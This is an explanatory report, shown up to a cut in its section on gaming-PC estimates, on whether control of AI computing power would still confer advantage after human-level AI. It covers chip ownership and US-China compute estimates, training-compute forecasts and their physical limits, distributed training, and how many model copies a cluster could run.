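# Whether control of computing power would still matter after human-level AI

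## What compute is, who holds it, and what human-level AI would change

Compute is the computing power used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. It comes from specialised chips. A few American companies own most of these chips and one company in Taiwan makes almost all of them, so governments now treat them as a strategic good and argue over who may buy them. The argument is partly about the future. If several firms or states had AI systems that could do the work of skilled people, would the one with the most chips still have more power than the rest?

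Control of computing power could still matter after human-level AI because, if chips can stand in for staff, an actor with ten times the chips has something like ten times the staff. But it might not, because AI methods keep needing less compute, rivals copy one another's models, and the ten-thousandth analyst may add little to the work of the first thousand. It is important to distinguish how much compute an actor needs to have human-level AI at all from what it gains by having more compute than others.

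### Counting compute

An AI model is a large set of numbers, called parameters, and a procedure that uses them to turn an input into an output. Developers create a model through training, which adjusts its parameters using a large amount of data. Inference means running the finished model, which happens each time somebody asks a chatbot a question or gives it a task. A developer pays for training once per model but pays for inference every time the model is used.

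Both consist of arithmetic. A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one operation, such as a multiplication, on decimal numbers. The size of a job is measured in FLOP, and the speed of hardware in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). The H100, a chip released in 2022 by the American designer Nvidia, can reach about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s if it stores each number in a coarse 8-bit format that suits AI work. A thousand H100s running for 100 days could therefore do at most about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Real jobs fall well short of this peak because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

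The H100 has many competitors and successors. *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI progress, lists Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium series among the main ones. To add up different chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. *AI Chip Owners*, Epoch AI's public database of who has bought which chips, does this by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplying the result by the number of chips. The peak rate of Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times the H100's, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

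The H100-equivalent is a convenient but somewhat misleading unit, because arithmetic is only one of the things that limit a chip. Memory and the links between chips also matter, above all in agentic work, where a model carries out a long task in many steps. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, describes the test load as requests that each have 262,000 tokens (word fragments) already in memory and about 1,000 new ones to process. Under that load, on Epoch's model, one Nvidia GB300 chip does the work of eight H200s, a far larger gap than their peak arithmetic would suggest. A workforce of AI systems would be an inference load, quite possibly of this kind, so a lead counted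 in H100-equivalents may understate the advantage of whoever has the newest chips. Epoch's measure of agentic capacity is also imperfect. When Epoch checked it by running an actual model, Kimi K3, the GB300 managed roughly half the predicted throughput.

A cluster is a set of chips networked to work on one job. Training a leading model takes a large cluster because the chips must exchange results constantly, whereas separate copies of a finished model can run in separate buildings. *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimates that Chinese firms rent about a fifth of their compute from data centres abroad. The estimate rises to a third for compute that could train the most advanced models, because the clusters Chinese firms rent abroad are much larger than those in China.

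### Human-level AI

In this report, human-level AI, often called artificial general intelligence or AGI, means AI that can do nearly all cognitive work as well as skilled people. Other writers use stricter or looser definitions, and their forecasts and compute estimates vary accordingly.

Real systems do not reach that bar on every task. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of proteins better than every rival method, but it could do nothing else. General-purpose models are uneven as well. In September 2026 Epoch AI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had set a record on Epoch's index of mathematical ability but trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering. In August 2026 a quarter of new mathematics preprints acknowledged some use of AI, up from 4% in April, and 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research.

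Human-level AI will probably arrive gradually. A firm might have AI programmers as good as its best people while still needing humans to run a laboratory or negotiate a contract. Chips would begin to replace labour one occupation at a time. If AI research were among the early occupations, a compute lead would have some of its effects before full human-level AI arrived.

### Owning, renting, hosting and supplying

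To say that somebody "controls" compute can mean four different things.

Ownership is the clearest form of control over compute, because an owner can move its chips from one use to another without anyone else's permission. At the end of 2025, Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents of AI compute, which was about a quarter of the world's total and more than any other company owned, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Most of that compute came from Google's own TPUs.

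OpenAI and Anthropic, the developers of ChatGPT and Claude, rent most of their computing power. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a cluster of about 300,000 H100-equivalents in Memphis, Tennessee, and part of its successor for up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The owner, xAI, is now part of SpaceX and competes with Anthropic in building AI models. A tenant can train and run whatever the contract allows for as long as the contract lasts, but outsiders can affect how long that is. In November 2026 the American cloud company Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to the Chinese firm Tencent after US officials had expressed concern, ChinaTalk reports.

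A state has a third kind of control over data centres on its territory, whoever owns them. Malaysia is the leading case, because three sites in its state of Johor hold roughly 94% of the overseas compute that Epoch tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. The Malaysian government can inspect such sites, tax them or refuse them electricity, but these powers do not let it design a model or decide what the tenants do with one. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) makes a related distinction between activities linked to firms headquartered in a country and activities on its territory. Companies headquartered in Switzerland occupy nine recorded positions in the AI supply chain, while operations on Swiss territory occupy one. For Vietnam, the figures are one and four. Liu and Turobov warn that neither connection is enough to establish government control.

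The supply of AI compute also depends on a few companies. Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI compute, according to Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026*, which also notes that one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. TSMC in turn depends on machines that few companies can build. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Introduction to AI chip making in China* highlights photolithography machines, which print circuits on silicon; the most advanced come from one Dutch firm, ASML. In its case against selling Nvidia's B30A chip to China, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that favours tight limits on chip sales to China, argues that restrictions on such equipment prevent Huawei and other Chinese firms from producing AI chips at scale.

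All four kinds can be present in one building. DayOne runs the two largest Johor sites. One customer provides 69% of DayOne's revenue, and ChinaTalk believes it is ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Malaysian law applies at the sites. Since November 2026, the United States has also required a licence for supplying chips to any data centre abroad that gives Chinese companies more than about 760 H100s' worth of compute. Calling the Johor chips "Malaysian", "Chinese" or "American" is therefore right in only one sense in each case.

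### Who holds compute now

By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold AI chips equivalent to roughly 20 million H100s, but not all were running. Epoch estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were running if data centres take three months to install chips, and about 12 million if they take six. Stanford HAI's total of 17.1 million is in the same range.

Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, own most of the world's AI compute. Analysts call them hyperscalers because of the size of their data centres. Epoch AI estimates that their combined share rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. Compute concentration, the share of the world's AI compute held by a few firms or states, was therefore already high and rising. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, less than any one of the leading American hyperscalers.

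Compute use is distributed differently from compute ownership. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used about 20% to 30% of the world's operational compute at the end of 2025, though it describes this estimate as more tentative than its usual work. The figure for OpenAI is the firmest because the company disclosed that its data centres drew 1.9 gigawatts, which is equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s based on the known power needs of Nvidia's chips. Anthropic probably had over a million H100-equivalents, and xAI probably had about 600,000 to 700,000. Google and Meta together owned about a third of the world's compute, but their leading AI laboratories may have used only half of that. The rest served cloud customers or ran the systems that select which posts and advertisements people see. Together, the five developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute.

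That gap may close. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's stock tripled each year. If the top two developers start with a fifth of the total and these growth rates continue, they would hold two fifths after two and a half years and about four fifths after five. Epoch offers this as a naive illustration and doubts that the trend can last that long, because the industry already spends close to $1 trillion a year.

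In a world with human-level AI, ownership of compute may be a more useful measure than usage. Owners could in many cases switch their chips from ranking advertisements to running AI workers if that earned more. A company that rents out chips would also have a new reason to keep them when a lease ended if it had its own human-level model. Neither is certain, because long contracts bind owners and a customer with a better model could outbid them. But a developer that uses a lot of compute and owns little of it is in a weaker position than its usage figures suggest.

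The United States has far more AI compute than China. In *Geopolitics of AI*, Epoch AI estimates from customs records and production data that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes for itself. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investor newsletter that reproduces the same data, gives June 2026 as the end of the period and reports that the American share of each year's new compute rose from 60–63% in 2022–2024 to 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. China received 18% of the chips by number, so its average chip is much less powerful than the average elsewhere.

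Because chip sales are growing so fast, a buyer's share of new supply soon becomes its share of the whole stock. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, the latest twelve months' sales make up about 60% of all the computing power ever sold, and the industry is already much larger than any figure for the end of 2025 shows.

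How far China lags in computing power depends heavily on which chips are counted. Its companies' recorded purchases come to 5% of the total, or a little over a million H100-equivalents. That figure excludes smuggled chips and chips that Chinese firms rent abroad. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million), and adding that median raises China's share to between 8% and 9%. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated the total of bought, domestically made, smuggled and rented chips by two separate methods. Both gave about 2.8 million H100-equivalents in April 2026, perhaps an eighth of the world's stock, though ChinaTalk is confident in that number only to within a factor of ten. Its estimate of the rented share fell from over a third in April to a fifth in November, after its analysts rebuilt their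 model.

Estimates of the American lead also depend on how compute is counted. *China’s AI runs on American chips*, from 80,000 Hours, an organisation that campaigns on the risks of AI, gives the United States about 16 times China's compute, while Epoch's delivery data imply a ratio of about seven. The higher figure is close to the result of comparing owners, since the five hyperscalers alone hold about 14 times as much compute as Chinese companies, while the lower one compares compute by location. Neither figure shows who uses the compute. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a survey of large clusters, notes the same limitation in its own map, because customers can use many of the machines from anywhere through the cloud.

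Other gaps in the data are harder to fill. Epoch assigns a significant minority of chips to unnamed "other" buyers. Its Chinese category covers companies, so it doesn't show what the Chinese state owns or could requisition. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026), who used Epoch's data on clusters, treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds because so little about China's data centres is public. The United States seems to have several times as much computing power as China under any of these counts, though the exact ratio is uncertain.

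### Having human-level AI and having more of it

The entry requirement is the minimum compute an actor needs to train or run one human-level system. A compute lead is the ratio of one actor's usable AI compute to a rival's. Either can change without the other changing.

Gains in algorithmic efficiency, which reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability, can let more countries build human-level AI without narrowing the leader's advantage in compute. For example, if three countries have 100, 5 and 0.5 units of compute, and training a human-level system takes one unit, only the first two can train one. If researchers then find methods that cut the requirement to a quarter of a unit, the third can too. But the first country still has 20 times the compute of the second and 200 times that of the third, and the better methods let it do more with its own chips as well.

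An actor may also avoid most of the compute needed for training. It can download an open-weight model, one whose parameters the developer has published, or steal a model's parameters. It can also use distillation, training its own model on another's outputs, which transfers part of the capability with relatively little compute. The actor still needs compute for inference, and ChinaTalk points out that deploying even a copied model at scale takes a good deal of it.

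In the present contest between the United States and China, a large lead in chips has come with only a short lead in capability. 80,000 Hours puts the American lead in chips at 16-fold, yet reports that China's best models score about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier. The ratio still matters because test scores measure how good a model is, not how many copies its owner can run or how many experiments its researchers can try. Chinese developers have also benefited from rented and smuggled American chips and from copying American models.

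### Four routes from compute to power

Compute could give an actor power by letting it build the first human-level system. More chips allow larger training runs and more experiments beforehand, so the developer with the most compute has a good chance of building one early. The value of that lead depends on how long others take to catch up and what the leader can do in the meantime. Six months might be enough for some purposes but too short to be useful for others.

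Even after rivals have built models of the same quality, a developer with more chips can run more copies of its model, and each copy can do separate work. Human experts take decades to raise and train, but a second copy of a trained model needs only the hardware to run on. In this way, a lead in compute becomes a lead in labour. How much this lead matters depends on whether extra labour keeps producing extra wealth or military strength, or whether the work runs short of something else, such as land, factories, data from experiments or time.

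Some of that labour could go into AI research. The AI systems doing this research would need compute both to run and for their experiments. If their discoveries made the next generation of AI researchers better, an actor with a modest lead might steadily widen it. This is less likely if ideas spread quickly to rivals, or if each discovery is harder to find than the last.

The fourth route is denial, which does not require a large stock of compute. The Netherlands, for example, has few AI chips but is home to ASML. A supplier can stop selling, a landlord can end a lease, and a host government can close a site. Any of these may keep a rival below the entry requirement or limit the number of systems it runs. A supplier's refusal leaves the rival's existing chips running, so its effect depends on how fast everyone else's compute is growing. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, so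 an actor that received no new chips that year would have ended it with a third of its former share.

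## How much compute it takes to train a human-level system

Nobody has built a human-level system, so researchers have to estimate how much compute it would take to train one. They can calculate how much compute existing models took, but they make such different assumptions about how much more a human-level system would need that their estimates range over seventeen powers of ten.

### The arithmetic of a training run

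The compute used in a training run equals the number of chips multiplied by each chip's peak speed, the share of that peak the chips achieve, and the length of the run in seconds.

Take 100,000 H100s running for 90 days. When it stores numbers in a 16-bit format, an H100 peaks at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, half its 8-bit speed. Chips on large runs typically reach 30% to 50% of their peak, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the methods behind its database of models. At 40%, the sum is:

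100,000 chips × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP

A developer that trains in the 8-bit format can get up to twice as much out of the same chips.

Another method is to count the operations. For each token of training data, a model does about two operations per parameter to make its prediction and about four more to work out how its parameters should change. Training compute is therefore roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI reports that Meta used 16,000 H100s for 72 days. At 40% of peak performance, the hardware method gives 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which agrees well with the operation count.

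Many recent models are "mixture of experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token, according to NVIDIA, so each token takes about an eighteenth as much compute as it would if the model used them all.

When developers publish neither set of details, Epoch infers compute from a model's test scores or from second-hand reports. It labels its weakest estimates "speculative", meaning that the true figure could be about 31 times higher or lower. One of these is its estimate that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train.

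The largest training run for which Epoch AI gives a figure is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. GPT-6 Astra probably took more. OpenAI called it the company's largest run, on more than 100,000 chips at one site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* reports that the chips were Nvidia's Grace Blackwell models. Each has a peak speed about 2.5 times that of an H100. If the run lasted 90 days at 40% of peak, it took about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the 16-bit format or 1.6 × 10²⁷ in the 8-bit format. The duration is a guess, so 10²⁷ is only a rough figure for the best models of late 2026.

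The final training run is also only part of what a developer spends on compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, while the final run for GPT-4.5, its largest model of that period, probably cost a little under $500 million. Most of the rest went on experiments, a pattern that Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) notes at other laboratories too. A developer that has to find a working training recipe itself may spend ten times as much as one that already knows the recipe and only has to pay for the final run.

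### Estimates from biology

The human brain is the only human-level system anyone can study. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the American funder Open Philanthropy, used it in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* to estimate the compute needed to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. An anchor is a biological quantity that might be similar to the compute a developer would need.

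Her lowest anchor was a human lifetime. If the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a figure the next section examines, a person who learns for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, uses 10²⁴ FLOP. Her highest anchor was evolution, because human learning depends on a brain that evolution produced. Adding up the activity of every nervous system in the history of animal life gives about 10⁴¹ FLOP.

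Cotra put most weight on calculations in between. These assume a neural network that does about as much computing per second as a brain, and estimate how much data it would need from the known behaviour of smaller networks. The result depends heavily on how long the system must act before it finds out whether it did well. A system learning to predict the next word gets feedback at once, but one learning to run a company might wait months. Cotra considered delays from about a second to several years, a range that changes the answer by many powers of ten. She combined all the anchors with forecasts of budgets, chip prices and algorithmic efficiency, and got a median date of about 2050. In 2022 she moved it up to about 2040.

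The lifetime anchor is too low for the methods developers now use. Training Grok 4 took 500 times as much compute, and even its successors are not human-level in every area. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 Epoch gave six models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.2, tasks from its own staff's work, and none met its standard for an employee. The evolution anchor cannot be tested, but models trained with roughly 10²⁷ FLOP already do a good deal of skilled work, which makes its estimate of 10⁴¹ hard to believe.

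Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, objected in 2021 that the compute used by a brain or by evolution is poor evidence of how much a machine that works differently would need. That seems right about any single anchor, but Cotra's framework is still useful for showing how wide the range of estimates becomes if we don't assume that the next few models will reach human level.

### Estimates from trends

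Another approach extrapolates from existing models. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Test scores have also risen, so one can extend both trends to estimate the compute at which AI would reach human level. This assumes that the trends continue and that the tests measure abilities an employer would pay for. It also requires a judgment about which score counts as human level, because no index of test scores defines one.

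Forecasters fill that gap with judgement. In *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (2025), Negele, Juijn and colleagues reviewed expert surveys and forecasting models and checked them against likely shortages of compute, data and ideas. They judged that AI could plausibly match people at most economically useful cognitive work between 2030 and 2040, or possibly earlier. In a 2024 study, Epoch AI calculated that training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. Such a run would exceed GPT-4's training compute by about the same factor as GPT-4's exceeded that of GPT-2, a 2019 model that could do little more than produce fluent text. Together these findings suggest that training a human-level system would take between 10²⁸ and 10³⁰ FLOP if it arrives early in the 2030 to 2040 window. The range is uncertain at both ends, since better methods could lower the requirement and the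 growth in training compute might not lead to human-level AI at all.

Training compute has already failed once to predict which of two models would be more capable. Until 2024, developers used about a hundred times as much compute for pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, as for post-training, which teaches it to carry out tasks. New ways to train models to reason step by step then made post-training far more productive. Epoch estimates that these methods cut the pre-training needed for a given performance roughly tenfold. In 2025, GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks even though its training run was smaller.

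Epoch predicted at the time that OpenAI would return to larger runs once it had learned to use the new methods at scale, and it did so with Astra. Growth in training compute may still have slowed, since fivefold growth from Grok 4 in July 2025 would give about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by September 2026, two to four times the rough figures for Astra.

### Scenarios

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected the largest cluster to reach a million H100-equivalents and a gigawatt (GW) of power around 2026, and ten times both around 2028. By 2030, the largest would have 100 million H100-equivalents, cost over a trillion dollars and draw 100 GW, more than a fifth of American electricity production. It could do about 6 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 90 days of 8-bit training. He assumed that AI would earn enough to justify the expense and that the United States would build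 the power stations.

Hardware growth has so far matched his schedule. Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known AI data centre, has about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. The next step, to 10 million in 2028, looks harder. He also thought human-level AI was plausible by 2027, which leaves little time for models that failed Epoch's employee test in November 2026 to reach that level.

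*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes a leading company that trains a model with 10²⁷ FLOP in 2025 and can soon train one with 10²⁸. By early 2027, its AI systems outperform the best human programmers. The accompanying forecast projected that the world's AI compute would grow to 435 GW by 2030. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which draws on the same group's later work, projects about 370 GW by 2031, up from about 30 GW at the start of 2026. It estimates that annual growth has already fallen from 3.4-fold to about 2.2-fold and will fall to 1.25-fold by 2031.

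Data center construction has followed these scenarios more closely than the size of training runs has. Colossus 2 could do about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in half a year of 8-bit training at 40% of peak, more than ten times the estimates for Astra. Developers have not yet used clusters this way, presumably because they also need the chips for customers and experiments. The size of the largest run currently depends on how developers choose to use their compute as well as on how much exists.

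### What could stop runs from growing

Epoch AI's 2024 study examined four physical limits and estimated the largest run that each would allow by 2030.

| Limit | Largest run by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power at one campus (1–5 GW) | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several sites (2–45 GW) | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency (delays within the run) | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

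Epoch expected power to be the first constraint on larger training runs. The cluster that trained Llama 3.1 405B needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would use 5,000 times as much compute, but Epoch assumed that chips would do four times as much per watt, that the 8-bit format would double efficiency again, and that runs would last three times as long. Together, these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so power would have to rise about 200-fold, to roughly 6 GW.

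The supply of power has grown faster than the study assumed. The study projected about 30 GW for AI in the United States by 2030, and Europe 2031's figures imply that the country already had about 20 GW at the start of 2026. Epoch assumed the largest company might hold a third of American AI capacity and use four fifths of that for one training run. With the same shares, Europe 2031's forecast for 2031 would give that company about 65 GW, enough for a run of about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. That power would be spread over many sites. A gigawatt site takes about two years to build, while a new transmission line in the United States typically takes ten. Money is less of an obstacle, because Epoch expects the power supply to cost only about 40% as much as the chips by 2030.

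A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would also need almost 20 million H100-equivalents. Since Epoch assumed that a single laboratory could get at most a fifth of production, the world would have to make about 100 million. In 2024 the shortages were in high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor, and in packaging, the step that joins the two. Output has since risen quickly. Epoch reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. That is about the number of H100s that analysts had expected Nvidia to ship in all of 2024. In *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, Satariano, Mozur and colleagues use Epoch's figures to project about 200 million AI chips in the world's data centres by the end of 2028.

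Europe 2031 predicts that the shortage will move to lithography. It assumes chip makers will have about 700 of the most advanced machines by 2031. If half of the machines' capacity went to AI, then between 2026 and 2031 they could produce enough chips to draw 390 to 430 GW, not far above the forecast of 370 GW. Limited supplies of memory and packaging could lower that maximum further.

Data also limits training, and extra chips do not create it. The largest known training sets in 2024 held about 15 trillion tokens, and Epoch estimated that the indexed web held about 500 trillion. Models learn most efficiently when their size grows in step with their data, so 30 times the data supports a model 30 times larger and a run with 900 times the compute. Text alone would therefore allow a run of about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Images, video and text written by other models could raise that figure. The shift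 to post-training has since created a second shortage, because reasoning models practise on tasks with answers that a computer can check, and good tasks take people time to design. A shortage of data would hold back the developer with the most chips first, which would give others time to match the size of its runs.

Latency matters because a model has to process one batch of data and adjust its parameters before it can start on the next. More chips allow larger batches, but beyond a certain size, each increase improves the model less. Communication between chips adds to the delay. In a mixture-of-experts model, the chips have to exchange results at every layer, and NVIDIA, which sells equipment to reduce this delay, says that adding chips eventually stops increasing speed. Its GB300 system links 72 chips in a rack so that each can exchange data with the others about nine times as fast as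 with chips outside the rack. Better links raise the latency limit, which Epoch's range already puts well above the other limits.

Developers could also run training for longer. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, according to Epoch AI, which thinks this trend may end around 2027. A year-long run finishes with year-old methods, so at some point developers would do better to wait and start with newer, better ones.

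### Whether the chips must stand together

A training run that needs 6 GW can be split across several smaller sites. The simplest way is to keep a copy of the model at each site, give each copy a different share of the data, and have the sites combine their adjustments to the model after every batch. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres, and Google did the same with Gemini 1.5.

The distance between data centres is a minor obstacle to training one model across them. Epoch AI considered an 11,000 km fibre loop joining the main American data centres. A signal takes about 55 milliseconds to go round, and the sites would need two trips to agree on an update. A 300-day run could therefore include 240 million updates, enough for about 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. The volume of data is a tighter limit. For a model with 16 trillion parameters, each exchange through a single 2024 network switch would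 take about five seconds, which would cap the run at around 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. But a company can raise that cap by laying more fibre and using more switches, which costs little compared with the chips.

Newer training methods reduce the amount of data that sites must exchange. With DiLoCo, for instance, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their results. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, report that such methods often cut communication by a factor of as much as 500, which could make ordinary internet connections sufficient. Prime Intellect, a start-up, used this approach to train INTELLECT-1, a model with about 10 billion parameters. Many contributors on different continents supplied the chips, which synchronised every 38 minutes. Models trained this way have scored worse than others of their size, and nobody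 has shown publicly that the methods work at the scale of the largest runs.

Kryś and colleagues distinguish two uses of these methods: one company linking its own data centres, and many volunteers pooling their chips with nobody in charge. Linking data centres could matter a great deal for the largest runs, but volunteer pools face a shortage of hardware. Folding@home, a project in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, had 280,000 graphics chips at its peak and was the first computing pool to pass 10¹⁸ operations per second. At that speed, with no losses, a run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take about ten years.

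Kryś and colleagues stress that low-communication training does not reduce the total compute a run needs. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, or about 105,000 H100-equivalents. If its chips reached 40% of peak, it could complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in under five months, but one of 2 × 10²⁸ would take more than seven years. Fifteen such sites working together could do the larger run in half a year, but they would contain as much compute as Colossus 2. Low-communication training would therefore do little for a country that is short of chips, though it would help one that has enough chips but no single site with enough power.

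### Whether a different method could need far less

These forecasts mostly assume that human-level AI will come from methods descended from today's. The human brain is the best reason to doubt that assumption. If the estimate of the brain's lifetime compute is right, a person becomes a skilled adult using about a thousandth of the compute that training Astra probably took, and much less text. If an AI method learned as efficiently, thousands of companies and universities could obtain enough compute to train a human-level system. However, the comparison overstates the brain's efficiency, because evolution had shaped the brain before it learned anything. A developer would have to search for an equally good design, which would also take compute.

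Some recent large runs have been disappointing. Grok 4 was pre-trained on more data than any earlier model, yet it was not clearly better than smaller ones such as GPT-5, as Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* points out. Some observers suspect that xAI lacked improvements its rivals had found. If so, the case shows that better training methods can make up for a smaller run, but not that anyone can reach the frontier with a small one. The reasoning methods behind GPT-5 are better evidence that compute requirements can fall suddenly. However, they reduced requirements by a factor of ten, while comparison with the brain suggests a factor of a thousand is possible, and OpenAI then used them in a larger run.

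A model trained with 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ FLOP would be more convincing evidence if it matched the leading models on a wide range of work that its developer had not prepared it for, without being distilled from a larger model. Outsiders would need to know which chips were used and for how long, and to repeat the result. They should then train the same kind of model with a hundred times more compute. If the extra compute barely improved the model, large clusters would offer little advantage in training. If it improved the model a great deal, many more actors could have human-level AI, but those with the most chips would still have the best models.

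## How much compute it takes to run a human-level system, and how many copies a cluster supports

Every copy of a human-level system needs compute for as long as it works. The number of copies a cluster can run equals its usable speed divided by the speed that one copy needs:

copies = chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation ÷ FLOP/s per copy

A cluster's usable speed is its chips' combined peak speed multiplied by utilisation, the share of that peak they achieve. This is fairly easy to estimate. The compute one copy needs is much harder to estimate because no human-level system exists, so researchers base their estimates on either the human brain or today's language models. For a cluster of 100,000 H100s, the brain-based estimate gives about 20,000 copies and the estimate based on language models gives about a million.

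### Estimates from the brain

In 2020 Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, asked how many operations per second would be enough to do any mental task a human brain can do. He consulted more than 30 experts and used four methods, which he summarises in Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*.

The method Carlsmith trusts most counts the signals between neurons. A brain has about 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections that carry these signals, and he estimates that a signal crosses each synapse every one to ten seconds, which makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. A computer might need one operation to reproduce a signal's effect on the receiving neuron, or a hundred if the biological details matter, so the total is between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

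The other methods serve mainly as checks. One compares part of the brain with software that does a similar job. A network that recognises images as fast as a person does needs only about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. Scaling that up to a whole brain gives about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s on the least favourable assumptions, not far above the first range. Scaling up from software that imitates the retina gives a higher estimate, between 10¹⁶ and 10²⁰ FLOP/s, though Carlsmith gives this little weight. Another method estimates a ceiling from the energy needed to erase information. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and a computer with that much power could do at most about 7 × 10²¹ ordinary operations a second. The last method, which Carlsmith did not examine in detail, uses the speed at which information moves around the brain.

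Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the human brain, and that there is a less than 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. A single H100 has a peak 16-bit speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. At 20% utilisation, a copy needing that much compute would take five H100s, so a cluster of 100,000 would run 20,000 copies. The same cluster would run 2 million copies if each needed 10¹³ FLOP/s, but only 200 if each needed 10¹⁷. If each needed 10²¹, a single copy would take 50 such clusters.

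These figures are estimates of how much compute would be enough, and a well-designed system might need much less. They apply only if the computer has enough memory and the right software, which Carlsmith thinks could be extremely hard to write.

### Whether a gaming PC would be enough

Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, argues that Carlsmith was too cautious. He gives a 75% probability that one high-end gaming PC of January 2023, with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card, could run a human-level AI at human speed, and an 85% probability that a gaming PC on sale in 2033 could run one at a fifth of human speed or faster. He sets a demanding standard, since the AI must be as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann. But he allows engineers about three years to make the software efficient after they learn how to build such a system, so his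 estimates do not describe the first human-level systems.

Byrnes first argues that the card can do the arithmetic fast enough. He takes the lower of Carlsmith's figures for synapses and assumes one operation per signal, which gives at most 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The 4090 peaks at 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. He considers even 10¹⁴ generous, because a programmer who understood how the brain learns would not have to imitate its neurons. Similarly, a laptop can multiply two numbers far faster than it can simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator doing the same multiplication. Byrnes suggests that avoiding this kind of simulation could reduce the compute needed by a factor of 100, but admits that he has not justified the number.

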